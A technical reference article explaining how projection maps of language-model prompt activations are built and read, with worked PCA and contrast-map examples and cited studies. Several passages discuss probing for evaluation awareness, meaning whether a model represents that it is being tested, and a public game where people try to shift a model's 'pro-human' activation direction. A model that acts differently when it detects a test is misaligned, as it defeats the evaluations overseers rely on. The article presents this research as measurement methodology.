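# Interactive projection maps of prompt activations

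## What a map of prompt activations shows

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers study to learn how the model processes its input. A projection map of prompt activations is a scatterplot of these lists. Each point represents one prompt, a text given to the model, and its two or three coordinates stand in for the thousands of numbers the model computed for that text. On an interactive map, the user can hover over a point to read the prompt, zoom or rotate the view, and switch to an earlier or later stage of the computation. People make these maps hoping that nearby points represent prompts the model processes in a similar way. This is only sometimes true, and most of the work is in finding out when it is.

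### One sentence on its way through a transformer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled short statements, such as "The city of Beijing is in China", to study how models represent true and false claims. For the paper's interactive page, they ran statements like this, each ending with a full stop, through Meta's LLaMA-13B. Like most language models, LLaMA is a transformer, a type of neural network.

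A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* gives the example of LLaMA's tokenizer splitting "brandy" into "br" and "andy". If we simplify by counting each word of the Beijing sentence as one token and the full stop as another, the sentence has eight tokens. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a learned table called the embedding matrix. In LLaMA-13B, each vector has 5,120 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "China" is the same in every sentence.

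The layers come next, one after another, and each has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier tokens, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and adds its own result. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer comes down to two additions, which in words are:

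- state in mid-layer = state before the layer + attention output
- state after the layer = state in mid-layer + feed-forward output

Layers only add to the vector at each token, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. In this reference, an activation is the state of the residual stream at one token and one layer. Other names in the literature for this kind of object include "hidden state", "latent state" and "context embedding".

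In LLaMA and similar models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The Beijing sentence and "The city of Beijing is in France." therefore have identical activations at the word "Beijing" in every layer, and first differ at the seventh token. Only the last token has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and this is the usual reason for taking a prompt's activation there. In the Beijing sentence, that token is the full stop, and Marks and Tegmark's page mostly shows its activation after layer 12.

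Every statement ends in a full stop, so the last token of every statement starts as the same row of the embedding matrix. LLaMA encodes word order by rotations inside attention and adds no position vector to the embeddings, so a map of the last token before the first layer would show hundreds of prompts as a single dot. Any difference between the dots at layer 12 comes from the earlier words, through attention. GPT-2, an older model, does add a position vector, so prompts of different lengths would appear as separate dots even before the first layer.

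The model uses the last token's vector to predict what text comes next. Nobody designed that vector to summarize the sentence, although Marks and Tegmark found signs that LLaMA-2 models gather information about a full statement at its closing punctuation.

### From a table of numbers to a scatterplot

Even a short prompt produces many activations. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so eight tokens give 256 vectors, or just over a million numbers, even if one records the residual stream only once per layer. The map maker normally keeps one of these vectors per prompt, from a chosen token and layer.

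The result is a table with one row per prompt. One of Marks and Tegmark's smaller collections holds 354 negated translation claims, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". With 5,120 numbers per prompt, its table has 354 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 1.8 million entries. Each row is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, called the full space. Distances and angles are calculated there the same way as in two dimensions, although nobody can picture the space.

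There is little reason to expect any single column of residual stream activations to record a property such as whether the text is about a city. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. The rotation would change the numbers in every column but not the distances and angles between rows, so maps of the residual stream are based on those distances and angles rather than on single columns.

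A projection is a rule that gives each row two or three coordinates. In a linear projection, every coordinate is a weighted sum of all the columns. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 give the row (3, 4, 7) the coordinate 5, and the 7 has no effect. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights that spread the points out as widely as possible, while a contrast direction takes its weights from the difference between two labelled groups of prompts. The nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points so that near neighbours in the full space tend to stay close on the screen. Colours usually come from the map maker's own labels, which PCA and the standard forms of t-SNE and UMAP don't use to place the points.

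### Distance, direction and the other words used about maps

Three imaginary prompts, each represented by two numbers, are enough to explain most of the vocabulary: A is (3, 4), B is (6, 8) and C is (4, 3).

Distance is the length of the straight line between two points. A and B differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other, so the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For A and B that is (3×6 + 4×8) / (5×10) = 1, the highest possible value. A value of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

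| Pair | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A (3, 4) and B (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| A (3, 4) and C (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |

So A's nearest neighbour is C by distance and B by cosine similarity. Both answers are correct, so a claim that two prompts are "close" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure. The choice matters in practice because activations differ a good deal in length. ICLR Blogposts found that in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B their average length grows from layer to layer, so a distance of 5 in an early layer is hardly comparable to a distance of 5 in a late one.

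Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average, and is calculated as the average squared distance from it. The numbers 2 and 8 have an average of 5 and each lies 3 away from it, so their variance is 9. The numbers 4 and 6 have a variance of 1. If those two pairs were the columns of a table, the first column would hold nine tenths of the total variance. A large variance shows that prompts differ a lot in some respect, but that respect may be as trivial as the wording of a template.

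A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. The points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) form one cluster, and (8, 9) and (9, 9) form another, because points in the same group are at most 1.5 apart and the groups are almost 10 apart. Real activations seldom separate this clearly, and where one cluster ends often depends on the threshold or the viewer's judgment.

A direction in the space is usually written as a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each of a prompt's entries by the matching entry of this vector and adding the results shows how far the prompt lies along the direction, which is 5 for A, 4.8 for C and 10 for B. Directions interest researchers because some correspond to recognisable properties. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives something like a "female"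 direction.

A linear probe uses a direction as a classifier. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a common form, which multiplies the activation by a list of learned weights to get one score, then uses the sigmoid function to turn that score into a value between 0 and 1. With weights (1, −1), C's score of 1 becomes 0.73 and A's score of −1 becomes 0.27. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match the labels of example prompts as closely as possible.

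The probe uses all the columns, while the map shows only two or three coordinates, so the probe can separate prompts that overlap on the map. For example, if two prompts have activations (5, 2, 1) and (5, 2, −1), a map of the first two numbers puts them on the same spot, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) separates them. Overlap on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish two kinds of prompt.

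### Maps that look the same and show something else

Maps that look the same can come from quite different tables of activations. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a token map built from 1,000 sentences containing a word the user chooses. Each sentence contributes one point, which represents the activation of the chosen word rather than the whole sentence. For "die", the map showed clear clusters for three meanings of the word. Two neighbouring points on that map suggest that the sentences use "die" in the same sense, but the sentences may have nothing else in common. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) also presents a token map, but all its points come from a single question and its accompanying passage, one per token. The user can watch the words of the question move towards the facts relevant to it.

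A map of word embeddings has one point per word, regardless of context, so "bank" has the same location whether the text is about rivers or money. These embeddings can be part of a model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) presents a viewer from Google that can plot any array of numbers from a saved model in the same way. A map of weights can show how training has arranged the vocabulary, but not how the model processes a particular prompt.

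Feature maps are a newer source of confusion because their points represent directions in a model's activation space rather than prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of these directions, called features, ideally one for each recognisable property of text. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes about 65,000 features from each of 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and plots the ones related to chosen concepts. If the features for "food" and "animal" lie close together, the model represents the two concepts along similar directions, which is a different finding from two prompts having similar activations.

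Maps of document collections are the most similar to prompt maps, since their points are also texts. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) shows 196,630 wine reviews, which a model sorts so that the user can learn about the wines. A map of prompt activations instead uses texts to study the model.

Asking how many rows of the underlying table would change if someone edited one prompt can help identify the kind of map. One row would change for a prompt map, many for a token map of a single passage, and none for a map of weights or learned features.

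### What a user wants to know

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) lists users' tasks, drawn from the literature and a long collaboration with three language-processing experts. Its maps show words in context, but the tasks also apply to prompts and can be reduced to three questions.

A map of prompt activations can show which prompts the model treats alike. The user looks for neighbours, clusters, and directions along which prompts line up, and then has to explain why those prompts group together. When Marks and Tegmark mapped true and false claims about companies, the two coordinates mostly separated the sentences by which of three templates they followed. The model does distinguish these groups, but a user who expected truth to be the main difference would have misread the map.

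When activations are taken at a shared full stop, all LLaMA prompts start from the same vector, so any difference between two groups must first appear at some later layer. A layer view helps locate that layer by showing the same prompts at several depths. A probe can sometimes detect the difference at an earlier layer than a viewer can see it, because the difference may at first lie along a direction that the map leaves out.

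Two points can be close on a projection map but far apart in the full space, in which case they are called false neighbours. ICLR Blogposts report an example from a UMAP map of LLaMA-7B's internal vectors. Two outlying points practically overlapped, but the cosine similarity between their vectors was about 0.08. One belonged to a full stop in a passage of recipes and the other to a vertical bar in a different text. Outliers that all came from vertical bars had similarities of around 0.9 with each other. Nothing in the scatterplot showed that the two overlapping points were false neighbours.

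Interactive maps began with word embeddings. After word2vec made these vectors popular in 2013, researchers built viewers for analogies and word neighbourhoods. Google released the Embedding Projector as open source on 7 December 2016 (Smilkov, *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*, 2016). Its users could search for a point, list its neighbours and rotate the points in three dimensions. Transformers then made the vectors depend on context and gave every token a new one at each layer, so later viewers let users choose the layer. Coenen and colleagues offered this choice in 2019, van Aken and colleagues added a slider through all 12 or 24 layers of BERT in 2020, and *VL-InterpreT* (2022) offered a choice of layer for a model that handles images together with text. Emblaze, one of the tools that *WizMap* (2023) lists, traced how points move between two embeddings. Marks and Tegmark's page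 also showed maps across layers, with one point for each whole statement. By 2025 Sevastjanova and colleagues were linking the maps of successive layers side by side and displaying measures of distortion with the points.

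## Choosing prompts and extracting their activations

Before running a projection, the map maker has to choose the prompts, the token and layer to take activations from, and whether to rescale those activations. Each choice can create or erase clusters on the map.

### Matched pairs and varied collections

One approach is to write prompts in pairs that differ in one respect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models represent that someone is testing them, used 16 such pairs. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other mentions a benchmark or test. Style, length and topic match within each pair, so topic is unlikely to be the reason if the help requests and the test prompts separate on a map.

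The other approach is to collect varied texts that happen to have the property or lack it. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) used both approaches to compare ways of turning a passage into one vector. For seven concepts, such as hedging, Agarwal removed the telltale words from a passage and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length. For the other ten, Agarwal sampled the two groups of texts separately. The academic-tone passages were abstracts of scientific papers, and their counterparts were Reddit posts. A map would probably separate those two groups very well, but perhaps because of their subject matter rather than their tone.

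Varied collections are still useful when nobody knows in advance which differences matter, and they can show whether a pattern holds beyond one wording. Matched pairs are weak at showing this. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical task texts in 36 combinations of "this is a test" and "this is ordinary use" wordings, and computed the contrast direction for each combination in ten models. Two directions from the same wording, each based on a different half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding more tasks to one wording therefore gains very little, and a map maker with limited time is better off writing more wordings.

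### Length, template and topic

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily a prompt's template can be mistaken for evidence of evaluation awareness. The study compared benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests. The questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled the requests to match them in length. A linear probe trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation.

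Devbunova next had another model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, without any mention of a test. The same probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation, because it had mostly learned the layout. When a second probe was trained on data that included both layouts in both groups, the error fell to 7.2%. However, this probe may partly have learned to recognise a single dialogue dataset, which supplied all the informal evaluation prompts.

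The equivalent precaution for a map is to colour the points by length, template and source as well as by the label of interest. Another quick check is to try separating the groups without using the language model. Noël trained a classifier on word counts to separate the evaluation and deployment prompts that earlier studies had used. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone reached 0.595. AUROC is the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If word counts separate two groups this well, their separation on a map is weak evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

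### When the last tokens differ

The final token can separate two groups of prompts before the model has done any processing. Suppose someone compares blunt requests, such as "Close the window.", with polite ones, such as "Could you close the window?". The blunt requests all end in a full stop and the polite ones in a question mark. In a model like LLaMA, which adds no position vector, all prompts in a group therefore have the same last-token activation before the first layer, and a map of these activations has two dots, one per group.

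Now suppose the layers respond only to the object of the request, and add exactly the same numbers to the blunt and polite versions:

| Request | Added by the layers | Blunt version | Polite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Door | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (1, 6) |
| Lamp | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | (2, 5) |

Points within a group are at most 1.4 apart, while the closest blunt and polite points are 4.2 apart. The map therefore shows two clusters, although the layers in this example do nothing with politeness. In a real model, the layers would also process the two punctuation marks differently, so the gap could grow or shrink with depth.

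The remedy is to end every prompt with the same token, then check the result by mapping the activations from before the first layer. With LLaMA, all the points on that map should fall on one spot. But sharing a last token only removes the direct contribution of different final tokens. If a question mark comes just before the shared token, attention can still carry information from it forward.

### Which token to read

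Chat models make it easier to get a shared last token. They receive the user's text inside a template, with fixed markers before and after it. The last marker before the answer is the same for every prompt, so reading the activation there gives all prompts the same starting vector without rewriting them. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from this position, so the activation may reflect how the answer will begin as well as what the prompt was about.

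Fixed text after the content can change what the activation holds. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7b-chat student essays together with the essay question and a closing instruction to evaluate the essay, then predicted human grades from activations at the final token. Agreement with the graders was 0.652, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.527 when the model was given only the essay. Both figures are inflated because Chi and colleagues picked the best attention head on the test data, but they did so in both cases. A map made with the instruction therefore shows essays that the model has been told to judge. The map maker may want this, but the caption should mention it.

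The main alternative to using a single token's activation is to average the activations of all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that the mean treats all tokens equally, which dilutes a signal that only a few carry. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each activation dimension, preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. It also depends on the individual dimensions, which have no special meaning in the residual stream.

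The evidence from current models doesn't favour one rule everywhere. Agarwal tested 19 of them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. These are the average AUROCs of linear probes over 17 concepts:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule overall (window-based) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
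| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The first token is useless here because it comes before the passage and can't attend to it. The differences between rules are larger on some concepts than the averages suggest, since some concepts were easy under almost any rule and results on others were close to chance. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token remains a reasonable default for short prompts with a shared ending, but for long passages it is worth making a second map from the mean activation.

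The choice of token position also affects comparisons between layers. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which studied Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, found that activations averaged over tokens were informative at earlier layers, while the last token generally did better at deeper ones. The layer where a difference appears therefore depends partly on which tokens are used. A direction found at one position also may not work at another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did not transfer to scoring every token in the text.

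With a linear projection, averaging a prompt's token activations and then projecting the result gives the same point as projecting each token and then averaging the coordinates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe in the second way. An interactive map could therefore show one point per prompt and, on a click, the individual tokens whose average it is. This doesn't work for nonlinear projections such as t-SNE or UMAP. Averages with weights learned from labels are less suitable for maps, because the labels influence where the points lie. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) learns its token weights this way.

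### Reading the prompt or the answer

A map of the prompt alone shows the model's state before it has written anything. One can also map the activations of the model's answer. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions, then checked whether captions of similar images had similar activations. On an alignment score with a maximum of 1, averaged answer tokens reached 0.410 and averaged prompt tokens 0.184. Averaging improved the score for answers, but for prompts it did no better than the best single tokens near the end. The main comparisons used the last layer, and prompt activations scored highest at intermediate layers, so the gap may be smaller if each uses its best layer.

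Generating answers takes longer and brings back some of the confounds above. Answers differ in length and wording, and refusals may cluster because they begin with the same phrase. Using the same prewritten answer for every prompt avoids this, but the activations then come from a model reading text it might never have written. When Wang and colleagues fed Qwen3 answers from a weaker model, OLMo3, alignment rose at first and then fell as more tokens entered the average. One of those answers wrongly placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. In the reverse case, OLMo3's activations aligned better on Qwen3's answers than on its own.

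### Six places to read within a layer

Choosing layer 12 still leaves open where in layer 12. Alex Ning, Vainateya Rangaraju and Yen-Ling Kuo, who wrote the ICLR Blogposts study of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, recorded six vectors per layer (or "block", in their terms) at every token:

1. the normalized copy of the residual stream that attention reads
2. the output of attention
3. the residual stream after adding that output
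4. the normalized copy that the feed-forward part reads
5. the output of the feed-forward part
6. the residual stream after adding that output

They call points 3 and 6 "post-add" and the others "pre-add". In this reference, "activation" means a post-add activation, usually the one at point 6.

A map of attention outputs can look very different from a map of the residual stream after those outputs are added. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) for two prompts, and attention adds (0, 1) to one and (0, −1) to the other. The attention outputs have a cosine similarity of −1, but the resulting streams, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a similarity of 0.98. A map of outputs can thus show a sharp contrast between prompts whose residual streams are still nearly parallel. ICLR Blogposts found that attention and feed-forward outputs occupy separate regions of its maps, but this finding applies to the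 vectors before they are added to the stream. Chi and colleagues' map used the output of a single attention head, with 128 numbers per essay, so it isn't comparable with a residual stream map of the same essays.

### Very long vectors

A vector's norm is its length, or distance from the origin. ICLR Blogposts measured norms on old books from Project Gutenberg, using 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B. In the middle layers of both models, the first token had a far larger norm than the rest. The special start marker that LLaMA normally receives as its first token wasn't the cause, since most ordinary tokens also had very large norms when they came first. These norms were small in the earliest layers, very large in the middle and small again at the end.

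The norms of the other tokens grew only gradually with depth until they jumped in the last block. They then dropped after the final normalization, which rescales the activations just before the model computes its prediction. The study names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, as in the smallest GPT-2, so it is unclear which model was used.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the cause of the first-token norms in Llama and Qwen models, up to Qwen3. One or two early components write extreme values into a few columns. These stay in the residual stream until late components write values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the early and late writes happen in the second and 31st of 32 layers. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts such values at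 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They aren't universal. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate inside attention cut the largest value from 1,053 to 125. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), other tokens with little meaning of their own can also have extreme values, so listing the norms is worthwhile even when every prompt ends in a seemingly harmless full stop.

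A map of last tokens normally leaves out the first token, but a mean over all tokens includes it. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one column and all other tokens have 0. The mean for that column is 100 in a prompt of 10 tokens and 50 in a prompt of 20. The main axis of the map would show prompt length.

PCA is especially vulnerable to unusually long vectors because it finds the directions of greatest variance, which depends on squared distances. For example, if two prompts are at (2, 0), two are at (−2, 0), and one is at (0, 100), the first column has a variance of 3.2 and the second 1,600. The first principal component therefore follows the second column and accounts for 99.8% of the total variance, and all four ordinary prompts land on the same point along it. The second component separates the two pairs, but on a plot with equal scales they are only 4 units apart, while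 the other axis spans 100.

### What each kind of scaling removes

Dropping the first token removes that vector and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, the two pairs then account for all the variance. This is the mildest remedy, and ICLR Blogposts often used it. It doesn't address other long vectors, or norms that grow with depth when several layers share one map.

Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its norm, so that only direction remains. The five points become two at (1, 0), two at (−1, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the first component now follows the first column, with 83% of the variance. There is a good argument for this in models like LLaMA, where the input to every attention and feed-forward part is a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. But the norm still affects how far a later addition can turn the vector, and scaling merges prompts that differ mainly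 in norm. ICLR Blogposts used unit length to map all layers together, because the long vectors of the late layers otherwise dominated.

Centring all data together means subtracting the overall mean from every row. This removes what all prompts have in common without changing the distances between them, but it does change cosine similarities. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their similarity falls from 0.98 to −1. Standard PCA includes this step, but ICLR Blogposts left it out to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the first component of these two points would lie along the first coordinate, which they share, instead of the second, where they differ.

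Centring each dataset separately also removes the differences between the datasets' means. Suppose that along some direction true statements about cities lie at 11 and false ones at 9, while true statements about companies lie at 1 and false ones at −1. Centring the two datasets together puts the four groups at 6, 4, −4 and −6, so they differ most by topic. Centring them separately puts true statements at 1 and false ones at −1 for both topics. Marks and Tegmark used separate centring in their maps of true and false statements.

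Centring each dataset separately can also erase the average difference between true and false statements. This happens if one dataset is entirely true and the other entirely false, because both means move to 0. Unequal proportions cause a subtler error. With three true statements and one false one about cities, and the reverse about companies, the true statements end up at 0.5 for cities and 1.5 for companies. Separate centring is safest when each dataset has the same share of each label.

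These steps can be combined, but their order matters. For example, scaling to unit length after centring pushes prompts near the average out to the same distance from it as all the others.

### A record for each map

Processing choices left out of a published description can change the result. Noël tried to reproduce published probe scores and had to guess whether the original pipeline had dropped the start marker and whitespace tokens, shortened long prompts, or used a particular kind of line break. Across 12 versions that fitted the published description, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, about ten times as much as differences between models did.

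The record should also include the numerical precision used to run the model. Many people run models in bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1,000, it can represent only every fourth whole number, so small differences between prompts disappear in the columns with extreme values.

The table lists what to write down, with Devbunova's study as an example. Saving the unscaled activations as well lets others try a different scaling without running the model again.

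| Item | What to record | Devbunova's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Precision | Number format for the model and for later calculations | bfloat16 for the model, float32 for the probes |
| Prompts | Full text with template and line breaks, sources, any shortening | Benchmark questions and length-matched chat requests, 1,076 of each, not shortened |
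| Position | Token or averaging rule, and any tokens left out | Last token |
| Layer | Number, whether counting starts at 0, and capture point | Ten layers from 8 to 31, counted from 0; residual stream before the final normalization |
| Scaling | Every step in order, and which data supplied the means | Each column centred and divided by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training prompts |

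## Linear maps: principal components and a chosen contrast

A linear map needs only an average activation and two directions in the full activation space, or three for a three-dimensional view. Each prompt's coordinates show how far it lies from the average along each direction. The first direction of a contrast map depends on the prompts' labels, so the map can show a difference that PCA leaves out.

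### PCA step by step

Six imaginary activations, each with three numbers (x, y and z), illustrate the whole calculation. They cover three topics, each appearing once in group A and once in group B. The groups could be polite and blunt versions of the same requests. Here x and y depend only on the topic, and z depends only on the group.

| Topic | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−10, −4, 1) | (−10, −4, −1) |
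| Second | (0, 8, 1) | (0, 8, −1) |
| Third | (10, −4, 1) | (10, −4, −1) |

The steps below follow *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014), except that each prompt is a row instead of a column.

1. Stack the activations into a table X with one row per prompt. In the example it has six rows and three columns.
2. Centre the table by subtracting the average row from every row. The averages here are all 0, so nothing changes.
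3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the centred table as a product of three tables, X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and S holds one number per direction, its singular value, in descending order. In the example the directions are the x, y and z axes, and the singular values are 20, 13.9 and 2.4.
4. Keep the first two directions and compute each centred prompt's coordinate along them. The first topic lands at (−10, −4), the second at (0, 8) and the third at (10, −4).
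5. Square each singular value and divide by the sum of all the squares. The squares are 400, 192 and 6, which add up to 598, so the shares of variance are 66.9%, 32.1% and 1.0%.

The finished map shows three dots for six prompts because each A prompt lies exactly on the B prompt with the same topic. The map keeps 99% of the variance but none of the difference between the two groups, which z separates perfectly.

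The SVD works here because the directions in V are the ones along which the data vary most, as *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) explains. The first has the largest variance of any direction, the second has the largest among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) gives the variance along a direction as its squared singular value divided by the number of rows. *PCA* in the Python library scikit-learn divides by the number of rows minus one. The variance along x is 66.7 by the first rule and 80 by the second, but each direction's share of the total variance is the same under both.

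In real activations, each direction is a mixture of thousands of columns. For a table of 700 prompts and 5,120 columns, the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of columns varies together, has about 26 million entries. The SVD finds the same directions without building this matrix. By default, scikit-learn centres the columns but doesn't rescale them, and for a table of this size it uses a faster, approximate SVD that involves random numbers. Setting `random_state` to a fixed number makes the result reproducible.

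PCA also gives the plane with the smallest total squared distance to the points. That is a good reason to start with it, but it doesn't guarantee that the plane is informative about a particular question. PCA assumes that large variance means important structure, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. In the example, the assumption holds for someone interested in topics and fails for someone interested in the groups.

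### The arbitrary sign

The sign of each principal direction is arbitrary. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) points out that flipping the signs of a column of V and the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged. The left-right and up-down orientation of a PCA map therefore has no inherent meaning.

Statistical programs use different rules to choose a direction's sign, which *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) compares. Stata makes the sum of the direction's entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and the `princomp` function in R makes the first entry nonnegative. Given the direction (−0.6, 0.8), Stata and Matlab would keep it and R would flip it to (0.6, −0.8), so two people using different programs could publish mirror images of the same map.

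The arbitrary sign of a principal component mostly causes trouble when a viewer shows PCA maps of different layers one after another, because a flipped axis looks as if every prompt had moved to the other side. A simple remedy is to flip the axis whenever the average of a chosen labelled group is negative, but this fails when that average is close to 0. If two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can also rotate them within their plane, and no sign rule corrects that.

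### Placing a new prompt on an existing map

To add a prompt to a finished linear map, one takes its activation at the same layer and token position, applies the same scaling, subtracts the stored average and computes its coordinates along the stored directions. The existing points don't move. In scikit-learn, `fit` computes the average and the directions, and `transform` applies them to new rows.

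Suppose a new prompt has the activation (4, 2, 9). The PCA map from the example puts it at (4, 2), inside the triangle formed by the three topics. The dot looks ordinary, but the prompt lies 9 units from the plane of the map, while the original six are each 1 unit away. A viewer can calculate this distance for every new point. Here the squared distance from the average is 16 + 4 + 81 = 101, the map accounts for 16 + 4 = 20 of it, and the square root of the remaining 81 is 9. If this distance is much larger for a new prompt than for the old ones, the prompt's position on the map is little evidence of which prompts it resembles.

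A common mistake is to centre a new batch on its own average. If every prompt in the batch were about the third topic, they would all move from (10, −4) to (0, 0), where no topic lies. Rerunning PCA with the new prompts included changes the directions, which moves the old points too. A new map may be worthwhile if many prompts have been added, but its coordinates aren't comparable with those of the old one.

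A fixed direction also allows fair comparisons between people's attempts to influence a model, because every attempt is scored against the same direction. *I built a public arena where people attack a pro human* describes a game built on a "pro-human" direction in the activations of OLMo-3-32B. The developer trained a linear probe, removed the parts of its direction that matched length and sentiment, and then froze the result. When a player submits a text, the server puts it in front of 16 neutral prompts and measures the change in the activations' average cosine similarity with the frozen direction.

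### Building the map around a contrast

A contrast map starts from a difference that the map maker has chosen. *Activation Projection Explainer*, which documents an interactive viewer of this kind, gives the procedure in full:

1. Subtract the average of group B from the average of group A. In the example this gives (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, −1) = (0, 0, 2).
2. Divide the result by its length to get the contrast direction, which is (0, 0, 1) here.
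3. Centre all the activations and compute each one's coordinate along that direction. This is the horizontal coordinate p, and it is 1 for every A prompt and −1 for every B prompt.
4. Subtract p times the contrast direction from each centred activation. The remainders are (−10, −4, 0), (0, 8, 0) and (10, −4, 0), and each occurs twice.
5. Run PCA on the remainders and keep the first component, which is the x axis here. The coordinate along it is the vertical coordinate q.

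The six prompts now have six separate places:

| Topic | Group A (p, q) | Group B (p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −10) | (−1, −10) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Third | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) |

The horizontal axis accounts for 1.0% of the total variance and the vertical axis for 66.9%. The contrast map shows the groups but omits the 32.1% of variance along y, so the triangle of topics flattens into a line.

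Among all directions of length 1, the contrast direction puts the group averages furthest apart, while the first principal component has the largest variance. In the example, the averages are 2 apart along z and coincide along x, but the variance along x is almost 67 times the variance along z. The two methods give the same direction only when the difference between the groups is also the largest source of variation.

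Subtracting the contrast part in step 4 also removes the whole difference between the group averages, so groups A and B always have the same average height on a contrast map. Their heights can still differ in spread or shape.

The zero point on the horizontal axis lies midway between the group averages only when the groups are equally large. With three A prompts and one B prompt, the z values would average 0.5, which puts A at 0.5 and B at −1.5.

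The horizontal axis has a meaningful sign, since A minus B always points towards A. But the map maker uses the labels to build this axis, and in thousands of dimensions an axis built this way can separate even randomly labelled prompts. A gap on a contrast map is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap on a PCA map.

### The Activation Space Viewer

The *Activation Space Viewer* offers both kinds of map for the same activations. It is part of *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, an individual's exploratory project on steering AI models with written constitutions, which has not been peer reviewed. A notice on the viewer says that the code, data pipeline and commentary were produced with Claude Code, an AI system, and advises caution with the code and interpretations.

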